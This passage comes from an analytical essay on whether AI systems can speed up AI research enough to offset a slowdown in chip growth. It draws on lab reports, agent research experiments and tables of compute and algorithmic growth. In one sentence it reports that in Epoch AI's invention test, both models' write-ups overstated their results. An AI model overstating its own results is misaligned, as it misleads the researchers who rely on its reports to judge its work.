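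OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to post-train a smaller model, that is, to carry out the later training that makes a model useful. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that use of the new model also more than doubled the number of tokens generated per researcher. This figure measures how much researchers use AI, not how much they discover. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) concludes that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

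Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion in October, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

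Less than two months later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists build its successors, which is much weaker than AI building them alone. AI could also contribute a lot without speeding up overall progress, if it only made up for ideas getting harder to find. The October finding is still more useful evidence because it concerns the pace of progress, not just the amount of help.

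METR's October assessment of Anthropic points the other way, since METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the company's recent speedup. Anthropic may have used AI more effectively than Google. But its compute was also growing very fast, so its experience doesn't show what AI doing research could achieve without new chips.

### Tests of original research

Outside researchers have tested whether AI can do the parts of research that people still do at these companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.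 One of the agents' papers got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed servers. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had expected endless errors. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When an AI reviewer criticized their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

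The AI reviewer rejected every draft and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. If AI can reliably recognize good research, developers could use its verdicts as rewards in training, much as they use tests for code. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether AI can do this, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

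Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work they were grading. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend on one model. It is harder to say how much AI progress requires this kind of originality. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart.

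Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested invention more narrowly. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are poor evidence that they can invent.

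Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a similar research task without internet access, so that they could not copy other people's solutions. Newer models differed widely in how well they chose, ran and interpreted experiments, but none produced a fundamentally new method. Similarly, *An apple-picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on LessWrong, finds that AI has helped with several recent improvements in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, while the more fundamental ones came from people. One of these, the training method Muon, cut the training time by 21% on its own.

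Refining known methods may be enough to speed up research for a while. But if the refinements run out and there are no new methods to refine, the loop would look more like the bottom row of the first table than the top row.

### How the loop would change the effect of a winter

How much AI would need to help depends on how heavily research relies on chips. Suppose effective compute was growing about 15-fold a year before a winter, with compute itself growing fourfold. The table shows how fast algorithms would have to improve to maintain the 15-fold growth with fewer new chips. The last column compares the number of doublings per year.

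| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly gain needed from algorithms | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.7x | Same |
| 2x | 7.4x | 1.5 times |
| 1.4x | 10.6x | 1.8 times |
| None | 14.8x | 2.1 times |

If research did not depend on new chips, AI would only have to double the speed of algorithmic progress to make up for a complete halt in chip growth. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7 times, which is not far short of that. But if algorithms improve in proportion to compute, a winter with 1.4-fold compute growth would also cut the yearly gain from algorithms to 1.4-fold. AI would then have to make research more than seven times as fast, and the required speedup would grow as ideas got harder to find.

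Keeping up the old pace during a winter would also leave some delay, because without the winter developers would have had both the AI researchers and the extra chips, and would probably have moved faster.

The timing of the winter also matters. Suppose the loop is due to start in 12 months and produce transformative AI 12 months later. Suppose also that a lasting winter slows compute growth from 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold a year, so that any work that depends on compute takes roughly 2.7 times as long.

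| When the winter starts | Delay if the loop works on existing chips | Delay if compute limits research |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 months | 41 months |
| When the loop starts | None | 20 months |

If AI can speed up AI research using existing chips, a winter would delay transformative AI much only if it came before that process started. A forecaster who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would then have little reason to worry about a crash in 2028. But if compute limits the research, that crash would still cause a long delay.

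A winter is also less likely once the loop has started, because investors would have good reason to fund a company whose AI was visibly improving itself. But if disappointing AI causes a winter before then, the loop is probably further away than forecasters had thought, so they should not count on it to make up the lost time.

Even a successful loop would need money and chips outside the laboratory. A company that lost its funding would still have to pay for electricity and rent, and it might have to use its chips for customers instead of research. Changing the economy would take far more chips than running a research team, although better algorithms would let each chip do more work. Anthropic also points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The loop could therefore produce very capable AI during a winter, but the AI's effects on the economy could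 still be delayed.
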